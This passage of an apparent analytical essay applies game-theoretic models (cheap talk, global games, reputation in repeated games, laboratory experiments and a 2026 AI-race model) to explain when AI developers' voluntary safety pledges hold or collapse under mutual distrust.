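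Baliga and Sjöström cite several arms races that distrust appears to have started, including the one between Britain and Germany before 1914. These cases illustrate the mechanism but do not test it. They assume that most players would prefer mutual restraint, and they say their paper cannot settle the old dispute over whether wars come from mistrust or from a failure to deter an aggressor. If most AI developers would race whatever their rivals did, there would be little cooperation for doubt to prevent.

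### How unenforceable promises can help

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and binds nobody. A safety pledge without penalties comes close to this. Cheap talk seems useless here, because sincere and insincere developers have the same reason to send the most reassuring message. Baliga and Sjöström confirm that the obvious arrangement fails. If developers with low costs admitted they were likely to drop and those with high costs promised to keep, the multiplier condition would still lead everyone to drop.

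But they find a less obvious arrangement that works. Before acting, each player announces either "Dove", a conciliatory message, or "Hawk", an aggressive one. Players fall into three groups by cost. The "very tough" have the lowest costs and include all the racing types, the "fairly tough" have slightly higher costs, and everybody else is "normal". The very tough and the normal say Dove, and only the fairly tough say Hawk. In terms of pledges, the outcomes are as follows.

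| | B very tough (says Dove) | B fairly tough (says Hawk) | B normal (says Dove) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A very tough (says Dove)** | Both drop | Both drop | A drops, B keeps |
| **A fairly tough (says Hawk)** | Both drop | Both keep | Both drop |
| **A normal (says Dove)** | A keeps, B drops | Both drop | Both keep |

Very tough developers say Dove to exploit normal rivals. Normal developers say Dove because saying Hawk would lead both sides to drop their pledges, whichever rival they faced in almost every case. A fairly tough developer cares most about matching its rival. It loses so little by dropping its pledge that it won't risk trusting a Dove who may be lying, but it would rather keep the pledge if its rival does. It says Hawk to learn exactly what the rival will do.

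The fairly tough protect everyone else by being honest about their type. Once they have identified themselves, two sides that exchange Dove messages must each be either very tough or normal, which leaves a gap in the range of costs between those groups. Without types in that gap, the cascade cannot spread from one group to the other. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if racing types are rare enough, such messages lower the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

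The requirement that racing types be rare enough can be strict. With costs from 0 to 10, an exposure of 12 and 1% racing types, Baliga and Sjöström's equations class 15% of developers as very tough, 5% as fairly tough and 80% as normal. Cheap talk then raises the chance that both developers keep their pledges from zero to about 63%. In another 24% of cases, a very tough developer drops its pledge while a normal one keeps its own, and Baliga and Sjöström show that no equilibrium based on cheap talk can remove that risk without bringing back the full arms race. With 10% racing types the equations have no solution, so this remedy is not available. Even where it is available, the developers may ignore each other's messages, which is always an equilibrium too.

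Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of both honest and dishonest doves. They suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. Hitler was insincere when he agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's.

The result implies that talk between AI developers helps only if some of them decline to sound reassuring. When all the leading companies sign the same text, as they did at Seoul, their signatures cannot distinguish them in this way. A company that openly refuses to promise restraint may also be less dangerous to trust than it looks, since in this equilibrium the companies most determined to race are among those that promise.

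### Doubts about doubts

In the cases so far, the developers have been unsure about each other's private circumstances. Cooperation can also fail when they agree almost exactly about everything that matters, if neither can be sure how the other sees it. Economists study this problem with global games, in which each player receives its own slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the idea with a two-player investment example whose payoffs also work for pledges. A developer that keeps its pledge gets θ (theta) if its rival does too, and θ − 1 if the rival drops its own. A developer that drops its pledge always gets 0. Here θ can be read as the value of restraint, which is higher if the next generation of models is more dangerous. Whatever the other does, each developer keeps its pledge when θ is above 1 and drops it when θ is below 0. When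 θ is between 0 and 1 and both developers know it exactly, both keeping and both dropping are equilibria.

Now suppose each developer estimates θ from its own tests, with a small error. A developer whose estimate is below 0 will drop its pledge. One whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, so it sees at least a 50% chance that the rival will drop. Keeping is then worth at most 0 − 0.5, so it drops too. The same calculation leads a developer whose estimate is slightly above 0 to drop. This widens the range of estimates at which a rival will drop, so a developer with a slightly higher estimate drops as well. The argument continues upwards until it reaches an estimate of 0.5, where a 50% chance that the rival will drop makes keeping worth exactly 0. The same reasoning works downwards to 0.5 from developers whose estimates are above 1, who will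 certainly keep. In the only remaining equilibrium, each developer keeps its pledge if its estimate is above 0.5 and drops it if the estimate is below 0.5.

If the true value is 0.4 and tests are never wrong by more than 0.01, both developers know that they would get about 0.4 each by keeping their pledges and nothing by dropping them, yet both drop them. If A's estimate is 0.40, A knows that B's is at least 0.38. But if B's is 0.38, B must allow that A's could be 0.36, and at 0.36, A would have to allow that B's could be 0.34. After about twenty such steps, the developers reach an imaginary rival that would drop its pledge whatever the other did. Both know that restraint is worthwhile, but this is not common knowledge, which would require each to know that the other knows, and so on without end. Morris and Shin describe this as a "grain of doubt" with large consequences.

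Few executives reason through twenty layers, and Morris and Shin show that they do not need to. A player reaches the same decision by treating every possible share of cooperators among the other players as equally likely and choosing the best response. With one rival, this means assuming a 50% chance that the rival will keep its pledge, so the developer keeps its own if its trust threshold is below one-half and drops it if the threshold is above. Game theorists call this action risk-dominant, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare likewise describe risk dominance as roughly the best response to a uniform belief. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that, in games with two players and two actions, players have to choose the risk-dominant action as the errors in their signals shrink towards zero.

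With a threshold of two-thirds, the assurance game fails the test, so small private errors would end the pause. The same errors can also protect cooperation. If θ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.4 and the only equilibrium is for both to keep, whereas with perfect information both might have dropped. Uncertainty therefore favours whichever action is safer when a developer has no idea what its rival will do, and that action is not always racing.

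A larger group makes the test much harder to pass if a single racer can spoil the pause for everyone. With five developers, one whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest, so it sees only a one-in-five chance that all four rivals will keep to the pause. A joint pause would survive only if the trust threshold were below 20%, so the gain from pausing together would have to be more than four times the loss from pausing while somebody races.

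According to *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, experiments strongly support using global games to predict which equilibrium people will reach. But holding back a valuable product is a very different decision from a choice in a laboratory, and companies can talk to one another in ways that experimental subjects often cannot.

Global games and Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model describe different kinds of uncertainty. In a global game, the developers measure the same danger with slightly different tests, so one that sees a high risk expects its rival to see one too. In the arms race model, their costs are independent, and cooperation collapses only when there is a great deal of uncertainty. Real developers probably face both kinds. They share much of the evidence about what their models can do, but knowing one company's finances or its board's convictions reveals little about another's.

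If cooperation fails because each side reads a common danger slightly differently, a sufficiently accurate public signal can make it possible again, as Baliga and Sjöström note in discussing later work. Test results that all developers see, and know that the others have seen, would do more to restore cooperation than equally accurate results that each developer keeps to itself. But publicity also strengthens the effect of bad news. Morris and Shin observe that financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious, and argue that this can be rational because a public statement also shows each trader what the others have heard. Similarly, a public hint that one developer may withdraw could do more harm than the same hint passed privately to each rival.

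### When the pledge has a future

Developers decide repeatedly whether to keep their pledges, and the prospect of future cooperation should make them more willing to do so. *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (Chassang, 2010) examines how far this holds when players have slightly different information. In each round, two players choose whether to stay in a partnership or leave it, and the partnership ends for good as soon as either leaves. The value of staying changes from round to round, and each player sees it with a small error.

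As the errors shrink, the two players almost never make different choices, but what would happen if they did still affects whether they cooperate. In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning* (2007), which contains an early version of the paper, Chassang calls this the "ghost of miscoordination". He also shows that when payoffs barely change between rounds, cooperation is robust if the value of continuing it exceeds the temptation to cheat plus the loss from staying while the partner leaves. With perfect information, that value would only have to exceed the temptation.

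The prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier shows how much this second term can matter. If both developers race for ever after the first breach, continued cooperation is worth an extra 2 in every later round (4 rather than 2). If each round counts for a fraction β (beta) of the one before, those gains add up to 2β/(1 − β). The temptation to race is 1 (5 rather than 4), so with perfect information a joint pause can last if β is at least one-third. The loss from pausing alone is 2 (0 rather than 2), so with Chassang's private errors the gains must exceed the temptation and the loss combined, which is 3, and β must be above three-fifths. A developer that gives the next round half the weight of this one would keep its pledge with perfect information but drop it with private errors.

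If the payoff from pausing alone were −4 instead of 0, β would have to be above seven-ninths. Under perfect information, it would still only have to be above one-third, because a player that is certain of its partner never expects to pause alone. The payoff from an event that hardly ever happens can therefore determine whether the pledge survives. β falls if a developer thinks the competition may end soon, so believing that a decisive system is near would weaken cooperation with or without doubt about the partner.

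Unlike a one-shot global game, Chassang's repeated game can have more than one equilibrium. In one simulation in the thesis, where leaving immediately is worth 5, equilibria under perfect information can be worth anything from 5.3 to 9.9. Private errors reduce that range to a single outcome worth 7.4. When conditions vary less between rounds, two stable outcomes remain, worth 5.2 and 9.5, so the same two players could do well or badly depending on what they expect. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that the possibility of a game ending permanently can make a good reputation worthless even to a patient player, and identifies the conditions under which reputation still has value.

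Chassang's thesis also shows that wealth can help players cooperate when they fear miscoordination, because a rich player can more easily bear the loss if a partner walks out. This reverses the common prediction, based on perfect information and standard assumptions about risk aversion, that richer players find it harder to cooperate because they care less about the extra income. The result concerns individuals, and companies may view risk quite differently. Still, it gives a reason to expect a developer that depends on its next funding round to drop a pledge sooner than one with large profits from other products, even if both care equally about safety.

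### Where the argument fails

Low exposure to rivals' breaches stops the cascade, as the example with d = 6 showed. Exposure depends partly on the monitoring lag, since a developer that discovers a breach within days and can respond at once loses less than one that discovers it a year later. An escape clause like those Anthropic and OpenAI adopted should also reduce exposure, because it lets a developer stop keeping its pledge once a rival has pulled ahead. But it may also lower the cost of dropping, because a company can present its withdrawal as consistent with the rules. Suppose a clause halves exposure from 12 to 6 but also halves every developer's cost of dropping, so that costs run from 0 to 5. This doubles the number of racing types, and the share that drops still climbs to 100%, from 20% through 40%, 60% and 80%.

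Having few racing types is not enough to prevent a cascade, since 1% brought down every pledge in the example above. There must also be few developers that are almost racing types. Suppose that costs still run from 0 to 10 and exposure is still 12, but most developers have high costs, so that only 1% are below 1 and only a quarter are below 5 (F(c) is c²/100). The cascade then stops when 1.3% of developers are dropping, because each step adds too few developers to cause another. Everyone dropping is also an equilibrium, which the developers will reach if they initially believe that a rival is more than about 63% likely to drop. A small doubt therefore could not destroy the pledges, although a strong enough shock to confidence still could.

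Baliga and Sjöström note that the cascade also disappears in a 1997 model by Andrew Kydd, which has only greedy states and security-seeking ones. If greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm, and there are no states in between to spread the fear. Dividing AI developers into "responsible" and "reckless" therefore understates how fragile their pledges might be, because it leaves out the company that is fairly responsible but would drop its pledge at a 20% risk of falling behind.

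All these models also assume that a rival's racing makes racing more attractive. Economists call such actions strategic complements. The actions are strategic substitutes if a rival's racing makes restraint more attractive, as it might when two reckless developers are much more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds, in a general model of conflict, that actions are complements if conflict does little harm and striking first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. Models of AI firms differ on which case applies. In *Racing to Ruin*, the high-risk firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, so the actions are complements for that firm.

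With substitutes, doubt makes developers less likely to drop their pledges. Suppose costs again range from 0 to 10, but dropping against a keeper gains 4 and keeping against a dropper loses only 2. If developers were sure that their rivals would keep, 40% of them would drop. Once they allow for the chance that a rival will drop too, the share falls to a third, because some would rather hold back alone than race against a rival. This makes distrust less damaging, but it gives a developer a new reason to mislead. If it can convince its rival that it will race no matter what, the rival may hold back and leave it to race alone.

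## When does concern for reputation keep a pledge in force?

A developer can convince others that it is restrained or aggressive by acting that way. Economists first modelled this with aggression, starting from a puzzle about a chain store. The store has branches in many towns and faces a possible competitor in each, one town after another. When a competitor enters, the store can share the market or fight by slashing prices, which costs both money. It seems obvious that the store should fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest.

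The economist Reinhard Selten pointed out that backward induction rules this out. In the last town, the store has nobody left to deter, so it shares the market, and a fight in any earlier town then achieves nothing.

### How an uncommitted player imitates a committed one

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, solved the puzzle by assuming that competitors see a small chance that the store is tough, meaning that it gains from fighting and always fights. An ordinary store loses by fighting in any single town, but fighting lets it pass for a tough one. The table gives an example with payoffs that fit their model.

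| What happens in a town | Competitor gets | Ordinary store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store shares | 0.5 | 0 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | −0.5 | −1 |

A competitor enters if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 50%. In the last town, only a tough store fights, so the competitor stays out if it is more than 50% sure the store is tough.

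In the second-to-last town, an ordinary store may fight to influence the last competitor. But if ordinary stores always fought there, the last competitor would learn nothing from a fight. An ordinary store with a modest reputation therefore fights just often enough for a fight to raise the last competitor's belief to 50%. If the belief starts at p, Bayes' rule requires the overall chance of a fight to be p/0.5. The competitor in the second-to-last town stays out if that chance is above 50%, so its cut-off is p = 0.25. Repeating the calculation gives a cut-off of 0.5 to the power n when n towns remain.

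Suppose competitors initially think there is a 10% chance that the store is tough. A competitor stays out with four towns left, when the cut-off is 6.25%, but enters with three left, when it is 12.5%. In a chain of 100 towns, the first 97 competitors therefore stay out. If one did enter early, an ordinary store would certainly fight, because a loss of 1 now protects a gain of 2 in nearly every later town.

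Near the end, an ordinary store imitates a tough one less reliably. When the competitor enters with three towns left, an ordinary store fights only a third of the time. If it fights, competitors raise their estimate of the chance that it is tough to 25%, and the next competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out. If it shares the market, everyone knows that it is ordinary and all the remaining competitors enter. Kreps and Wilson show that this is essentially the only equilibrium, as long as competitors never treat a fight as a sign of weakness. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is tough keeps competitors out while more than ten towns remain.

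The same logic applies to a pledge. Suppose a developer would gain by breaking its pledge in any single round, but needs a partner's trust in every round. If the partner has a trust threshold of two-thirds, its cut-off with n rounds left is two-thirds to the power n. A 10% chance that the developer is committed is then enough to earn the partner's full trust until only five rounds remain, so even an uncommitted developer keeps its pledge until close to the end.

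Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results independently. In one of their examples, competitors have good alternatives elsewhere and think there is a one-in-a-million chance that the store always fights out of habit. If the store fights every time, at most nine competitors will ever enter, however many towns there are. Milgrom and Roberts also explain that outsiders might reasonably have such doubts because a firm consists of many people with their own preferences, so its choices need not follow a single aim. That is true of AI developers too, and a rival can seldom rule out that the people who insist on keeping a pledge will win the argument inside the company.

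Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more the more often a firm can use it and the less the firm discounts the future. AI developers can use theirs often, since they release new models every few months and each release gives them an occasion to keep or break a promise. It is less certain that they are patient. With the payoffs in the table, Kreps and Wilson's ordinary store gives up its reputation at the first challenge if it values the next round at less than a third of the present one. A developer that expects to run out of money, or to win the race, within a few rounds may be about that impatient.

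### A small chance of a cooperative rival

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires a different kind of doubt. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, assume that one player sees a small chance that the other follows tit for tat. In an example with the payoffs used earlier, each developer gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Developer A thinks there is a 10% chance that B follows tit for tat, and 100 rounds remain.

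A could pause until B first races, and then race in every later round. If B follows tit for tat, A gains 2 in each of the 100 rounds compared with mutual racing. If B is an ordinary player, A loses at most 2, in the single round when B races while A pauses. With a 0.1 probability that B follows tit for tat, A's expected gain is at least 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 2, or 18.2. An ordinary B also has good reason to keep imitating tit for tat, because once it races against a partner that has been pausing, both know that B is ordinary and both race in every round after that.

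Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with racing has an upper limit, which depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. With a 10% chance of tit for tat, their formula rules out racing while more than 73 rounds remain, provided the players reach an equilibrium that they could not both improve on. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they would pause in at least the first 927. With a 1% chance, the limit rises to 703 rounds. The limit can be far above the number of rounds in which a player would race. Against a rival that is certain to play tit for tat, it is ten rounds, although A would race only in the last.

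Cooperation can survive even when A knows that B is not a tit-for-tat player, as long as B is not sure that A knows. B then acts like one in the hope of deceiving A, and A pretends to be deceived because cooperation benefits A too. Two chief executives could privately consider each other's pledges insincere and still have reason to act as if they believed them.

The possibility that a rival has the payoffs of the assurance game supports cooperation less reliably than the possibility that it follows tit for tat. Kreps and colleagues also study a version in which each player sees a small chance that the other is a conditional type, meaning one with assurance game payoffs. Both can then cooperate until the last few rounds, but they may also race throughout, because a conditional type cooperates only if it expects cooperation. Each player must also be unsure of the other's payoffs. If everybody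 knows that A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, A will race in the last round. B will therefore race in that round too, even if it is a conditional type, and by backward induction both will race in every earlier round. This argument doesn't hold if B may be a tit-for-tat player, because such a player pauses in the last round if its rival paused in the one before.

A small doubt therefore supports cooperation in this model, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race a 1% chance of meeting a racing type made every pledge fail. Developers in that arms race choose once and have no record to consult, so each can only protect itself against the worst type. In a repeated game with visible actions, an ordinary player will imitate a cooperative type if that brings cooperation, but a racing type if rivals respond to aggression by backing down. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could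 obtain almost any outcome by choosing the initial doubt carefully, and they saw nothing in game theory that would determine which doubt to choose. Whether reputation keeps an AI developer's pledge in force depends heavily on which unusual type its rivals think it might be.

If both sides try to look tough, they can end up in a long and costly fight. Kreps and Wilson examine this by having the store repeatedly face a single competitor, which might also be a tough type that gains by entering even when the store fights. With the payoffs in the table and each side having a 10% chance of being tough, their equations imply that the competitor backs down at once in 68% of cases. Otherwise the two start a war of attrition, which can last for up to 90% of the game before one of them gives in, even if both are ordinary and lose money throughout. Similarly, two AI developers that each wanted to be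 seen as a racing type could keep racing after both would have preferred to stop.

### A patient player and its audience

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) gives a guarantee that holds in every equilibrium, whereas each example so far has had one particular equilibrium or a set of favourable ones. In the paper's model, a long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once but can see everything that happened before. If the opponents assign any positive probability to the player being committed to the strategy it would most like to commit to, a sufficiently patient player gets almost as much as it would if it could commit.

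The assurance game can illustrate why. Suppose a developer always pauses, and its opponents initially put a 10% probability on its being a committed type and have a trust threshold of two-thirds. An opponent that races must have thought the developer less than two-thirds likely to pause. When the developer pauses anyway, the probability that it is committed rises by a factor of at least 1.5. After five such rounds that probability exceeds 75%, so later opponents will pause too, and a patient developer can accept five bad rounds to reach that point.

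In the prisoner's dilemma, this guarantee does not help a developer that wants a joint pause, because an opponent that plays only once will race even if it is certain that the developer will pause. The guarantee also assumes short-lived opponents, but AI developers face one another for years. A long-lived rival may refuse to adapt to a developer's good reputation because it is building its own or expects the developer to give way. Customers and job applicants fit the assumption better, since each decides mostly on present merits and does not expect to change the company's conduct alone. So a developer may have stronger reputational reasons to keep a promise its customers care about than one that matters mainly to its rivals.

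Another problem is that distrust can last indefinitely when opponents have to trust a player before it can act, because a player that nobody trusts has no opportunity to prove itself. Pei (2020) notes this in *Trust and Betrayals*, which models a seller who promises good quality and buyers who decide whether to purchase. The model also drops the committed type. Every seller gains by cheating a buyer who trusts it, and sellers differ only in how much honesty costs them. This seems to describe AI companies better than a model in which some of them feel no temptation.

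Reputation still has value in Pei's model. Suppose a seller earns 1 by cheating a trusting buyer and 1 minus its private cost by being honest, and buyers trust it only if they are at least two-thirds sure it will be honest. If everyone knew that the seller's cost was 0.5, it could average at most 0.5 a round. If buyers think its cost might be only 0.1, Pei's result allows a patient seller with a cost of 0.5 to average up to about 0.64 by repeatedly building a reputation for honesty and then cheating buyers who trust it. In the equilibria that are best for the seller, a seller whose cost is between the lowest and highest possible values is honest about two-thirds of the time in the long run, just enough to satisfy the buyers. A developer that keeps most of its promises and breaks some may therefore be managing its reputation deliberately.

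A lost reputation may be hard to recover. Levine (2021) describes an equilibrium in which a player with a bad reputation behaves dishonestly and so keeps its bad reputation. A developer in that position gains little by keeping its next pledge if nobody will believe it has changed.

### What outsiders can see

The store in Kreps and Wilson's model loses its reputation the first time it shares a market, and they acknowledge that a reputation seems more powerful when it is easier to destroy. A breach of an AI developer's safety pledge is seldom so clear, and outsiders may not see it at all.

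Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, show what happens when opponents see only noisy signals of a long-lived player's actions. Applied to pledges, their main example gives a developer that others trust a payoff of 2 for keeping its pledge and 3 for breaking it. A developer that others do not trust gets 1 for breaking it. Suppose observers see a good sign 80% of the time when the developer keeps its pledge and 40% of the time when it breaks it. If they know the developer will keep its pledge only when doing so pays, it can average at most 1.5 a round, however patient it is. If they think it might be committed to keeping its pledge regardless, a sufficiently patient developer can expect to average close to 2, measured from the start of the game.

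But the benefit does not last. Cripps and colleagues prove that observers will almost certainly discover an ordinary developer's type eventually. As their beliefs settle, each new signal changes them less, so a single lapse does little damage to the developer's reputation. In the earlier example of a late safety report, A's confidence that B was committed fell from 80% to 57%. If A had begun 99.9% sure, the same report would have lowered its confidence only to 99.7%. An ordinary developer with such a good reputation has little reason to meet a deadline, and after it misses many, observers work out that it is ordinary.

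A reputation can still last if the promised behaviour is already an equilibrium of the game played once, as a joint pause is in the assurance game. It can also last if observers keep having new reasons for doubt. Cripps and colleagues point to models in which a player's type changes by chance over time, so the player must keep proving itself. New leaders or investors could have this effect on an AI company, and a takeover certainly could. Clearer monitoring would also help. When observers see every action, one breach exposes an ordinary type, and the fear of exposure can keep it honest indefinitely.

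Noise can also make a well-meaning player behave badly. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) describe a car mechanic who can tell whether a car needs a new engine or a tune-up. Dishonest mechanics always sell a new engine, so an honest mechanic who worries about looking dishonest will recommend a tune-up even when the car needs an engine. Customers realise his advice is useless and stop coming, so his concern for his reputation destroys all the value of his business.

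A careful AI developer could face the same trap when it finds that its pledge is badly written. If racing types often rewrite their pledges, a committed developer may keep a faulty safety test to avoid looking like one of them. Ely and Välimäki show that this loss can be avoided if everyone involved has long-run objectives. Rival developers and regulators generally have such objectives and can wait to see whether a revised pledge leads to safer conduct, but a customer choosing a model for next month has less reason to wait.

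### A prize worth more than a good name

A reputation protects a pledge only while the reputation's future value exceeds the gain from breaking the pledge now. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the future gains from cooperation add up to 18 for a developer that values each round at 90% of the one before, while the immediate gain from racing alone is usually 1. But if a breakthrough raised that immediate gain above 18, the developer would do better to race, even though nobody would cooperate with it again. If the developer expected the breakthrough to end the competition, it would have no future gains to lose, and even an immediate gain of 1 would be enough to make racing worthwhile.

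A long record of keeping pledges gives rivals little assurance that a developer would stop short of a decisive breakthrough. When ordinary and committed developers would both have kept a pledge, keeping it does not change anyone's belief about which type they are. In the chain store example, competitors are still only 10% sure that the store is tough after it has gone unchallenged in 96 towns. Most of the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were easy for them to keep, so even perfect compliance would be weak evidence of who would hold back near a breakthrough. A developer that expected an ordinary rival to race at that point might race first.

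Uncertainty about which round is the last can help keep a pledge in force. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. For AI developers, this uncertainty protects a pledge as long as they cannot tell the decisive round from any other until it is over. A developer that can recognise the breakthrough in its own laboratory before its rivals learn of it can keep its pledge until then and break it just when its reputation stops being useful.

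### What people do in experiments

In the laboratory, people build reputations roughly as these models predict. Camerer and Weigelt tested the chain store logic with a lending game in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (1988). One borrower faced eight lenders in turn, and each lender could see how the borrower had treated the earlier ones. In the main version, there was a one-in-three chance that the borrower's payoffs made repayment the better choice. Otherwise, the borrower earned more by defaulting on any single loan.

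With practice, ordinary borrowers usually repaid in the early rounds and defaulted more often towards the end, while lenders became more cautious. The theory fitted the results better if it assumed that players saw about a 17% chance that a borrower with ordinary payoffs would behave honestly anyway. Camerer and Weigelt called this a "homemade" prior because the subjects brought it to the experiment. If executives have similar beliefs about one another, they have some trust in each other's safety pledges before anyone has kept one.

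Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat model in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). Their subjects played 20 games of ten rounds. Some kept the same partner throughout a game, while others changed partners every round and so could not build a reputation. Another group knew they had a 50% chance of playing against a computer that followed tit for tat. Subjects who kept the same partner cooperated more than those who changed every round, and the chance of meeting the computer sustained cooperation further. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the results strongly supported the reputation model, though some subjects also seemed genuinely altruistic.

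Reputation does not stop people from learning to defect earlier. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel combined earlier experiments with a new one in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018). In the new experiment, subjects played many games in succession, each lasting four or eight rounds. Most came to follow a threshold strategy, in which they cooperated until a certain round, as long as the other player did, and then defected. As they gained experience, the first defection came earlier in games where cooperation had taken hold. Through trial and error, players were learning the logic of backward induction, which is to defect just before the other player does.

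Whether people began by cooperating depended heavily on the payoffs and the length of the game. Embrey and colleagues explain much of this with a measure close to the trust threshold, applied to the choice between always defecting and cooperating conditionally. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a developer choosing between tit for tat and permanent racing needs to be 29% sure that its rival follows tit for tat if the game lasts four rounds, but only 13% sure if it lasts eight. A longer game makes it easier to start cooperating, but it does not prevent cooperation from unravelling later.

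The unravelling can be very slow. Simulations by Embrey and colleagues suggest that it may continue long after an ordinary experiment would have ended. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before exploitation wiped it out.

In some ways, cooperation was easier in these experiments than it is in the AI industry. Subjects knew the payoffs, usually saw every action, and risked only a few dollars. But they also replayed the same short game many times and so learned when to defect. AI developers have only a few years of pledges to learn from, and no earlier race that ended in a decisive breakthrough. They may cooperate for longer than experienced subjects would, unless their strategists work out in advance how the last rounds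 would go.

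## What do formal models of the AI race say about distrust between firms?

*Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 working paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race that can end in a disaster for both firms. AI developers make their pledges to prevent such a disaster, but none of the games in the last section includes one. In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed. Each continues until it decides to stop, and it can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears, and they keep earning from what they have built.

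A firm whose rival has stopped compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with the hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 5% and has a 3% chance of ending them, the firm does better to continue.

### Firms that trust each other completely

Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops, and that it is common knowledge that both are rational. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the leading technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop for good, and so overestimated the profits from carrying on. At the upper limit, either firm in the race can end it by stopping first, because its rival will follow.

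In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market that grows as their technology improves. With the paper's illustrative values, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 periods, which is the lower limit, and the upper limit is about 3.5. In at least one equilibrium, the two firms continue to the upper limit. The model's formulas give a 44% chance of disaster on the way to the lower limit and 78% on the way to the upper one. In another example, where better technology cuts production costs, competition matters much less, and the limits are 0.51 and 0.59 periods.

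Complete trust therefore does not make the race safe. Even the monopolist in the first example accepts a 44% risk, because it counts only its own profits.

When news of a stop arrives after a random lag, a firm that stops first falls behind until its rival finds out, and the rival may still cause the disaster in the meantime. If the average lag is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, even though neither firm doubts that the other is rational. With shorter lags, both firms eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first, so they may race past the upper limit while they wait. When news travels fast, a firm gains little by waiting, and the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

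### Three zones of trust

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a racing type, which never stops, much as the competitors in Kreps and Wilson's model suspected that the store would always fight. All other firms are conditional types. The danger is set high enough that a conditional firm wants to stop at once if its rival does too. A firm's trust is the probability it gives to its rival being conditional.

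The numbers in this example are invented. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a period, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 25%. The hazard of disaster is 1 per period while either firm is developing, so a disaster arrives after one period on average. The firms discount the future at 30% a period, and news of a stop takes two periods on average to arrive. The table shows what each course of events is worth to a firm, in multiples of its current profit per period.

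| Course of events | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 3.333 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm races until it finds out | 2.051 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival stops when it finds out | 1.301 |
| Both race for ever | 0.952 |
| The firm stops, and the rival never does | 0.645 |

If two firms plan to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. A firm that resists this temptation gains 1.282 (3.333 rather than 2.051) if its rival is conditional, and loses 0.307 (0.645 rather than 0.952) if its rival is a racing type. The trust threshold is again the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is 19%.

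Without such a plan, a firm can only stop and hope that its rival will follow when it hears the news. Even against a conditional rival, the firm gains only 0.349 (1.301 rather than 0.952) because it waits two periods on average. It therefore needs 47% trust. These two thresholds divide trust into three zones.

| Trust | Equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|
| Low (below 19%) | In every equilibrium, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
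| Medium (19% to 47%) | There is an equilibrium in which conditional firms stop at once and another in which they never stop |
| High (above 47%) | Stopping at once is still an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the chance that two conditional firms both race for ever is at most the square of the upper threshold divided by trust, with both expressed as odds |

At 80% trust, the odds that a rival is conditional are 4 to 1. The upper threshold corresponds to odds of 0.88 to 1, so the limit in the high zone is (0.88/4)², or about 5%. But there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two firms is a racing type, which makes disaster certain whatever the other firm does.

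If its rival seems to keep going, a firm has to judge whether the rival is a racing type, a conditional type that is still holding out, or a firm that has stopped without the news having arrived. The longer the firm hears nothing, the more it should suspect a racing type, because news of a stop would probably have arrived by then. Suppose the firm is at first 80% confident that its rival is conditional, and that a conditional rival would, in three cases out of four, have stopped early enough for the news to arrive. Hearing nothing then lowers the odds that the rival is conditional from 4 to 1 to even, or 50%. A conditional firm that delays because it is afraid to go first therefore makes itself look like a racing type.

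The same inference explains the 5% limit. Suppose conditional firms sometimes held out forever. After a long silence, the odds that a rival still in the race was conditional would be four times the probability of holding out. If that probability were above 22%, trust would still be above 47%, and a firm would do better to stop first than to keep holding out. Each conditional firm can therefore hold out with a probability of at most 22%, so the chance that both do is at most about 5%.

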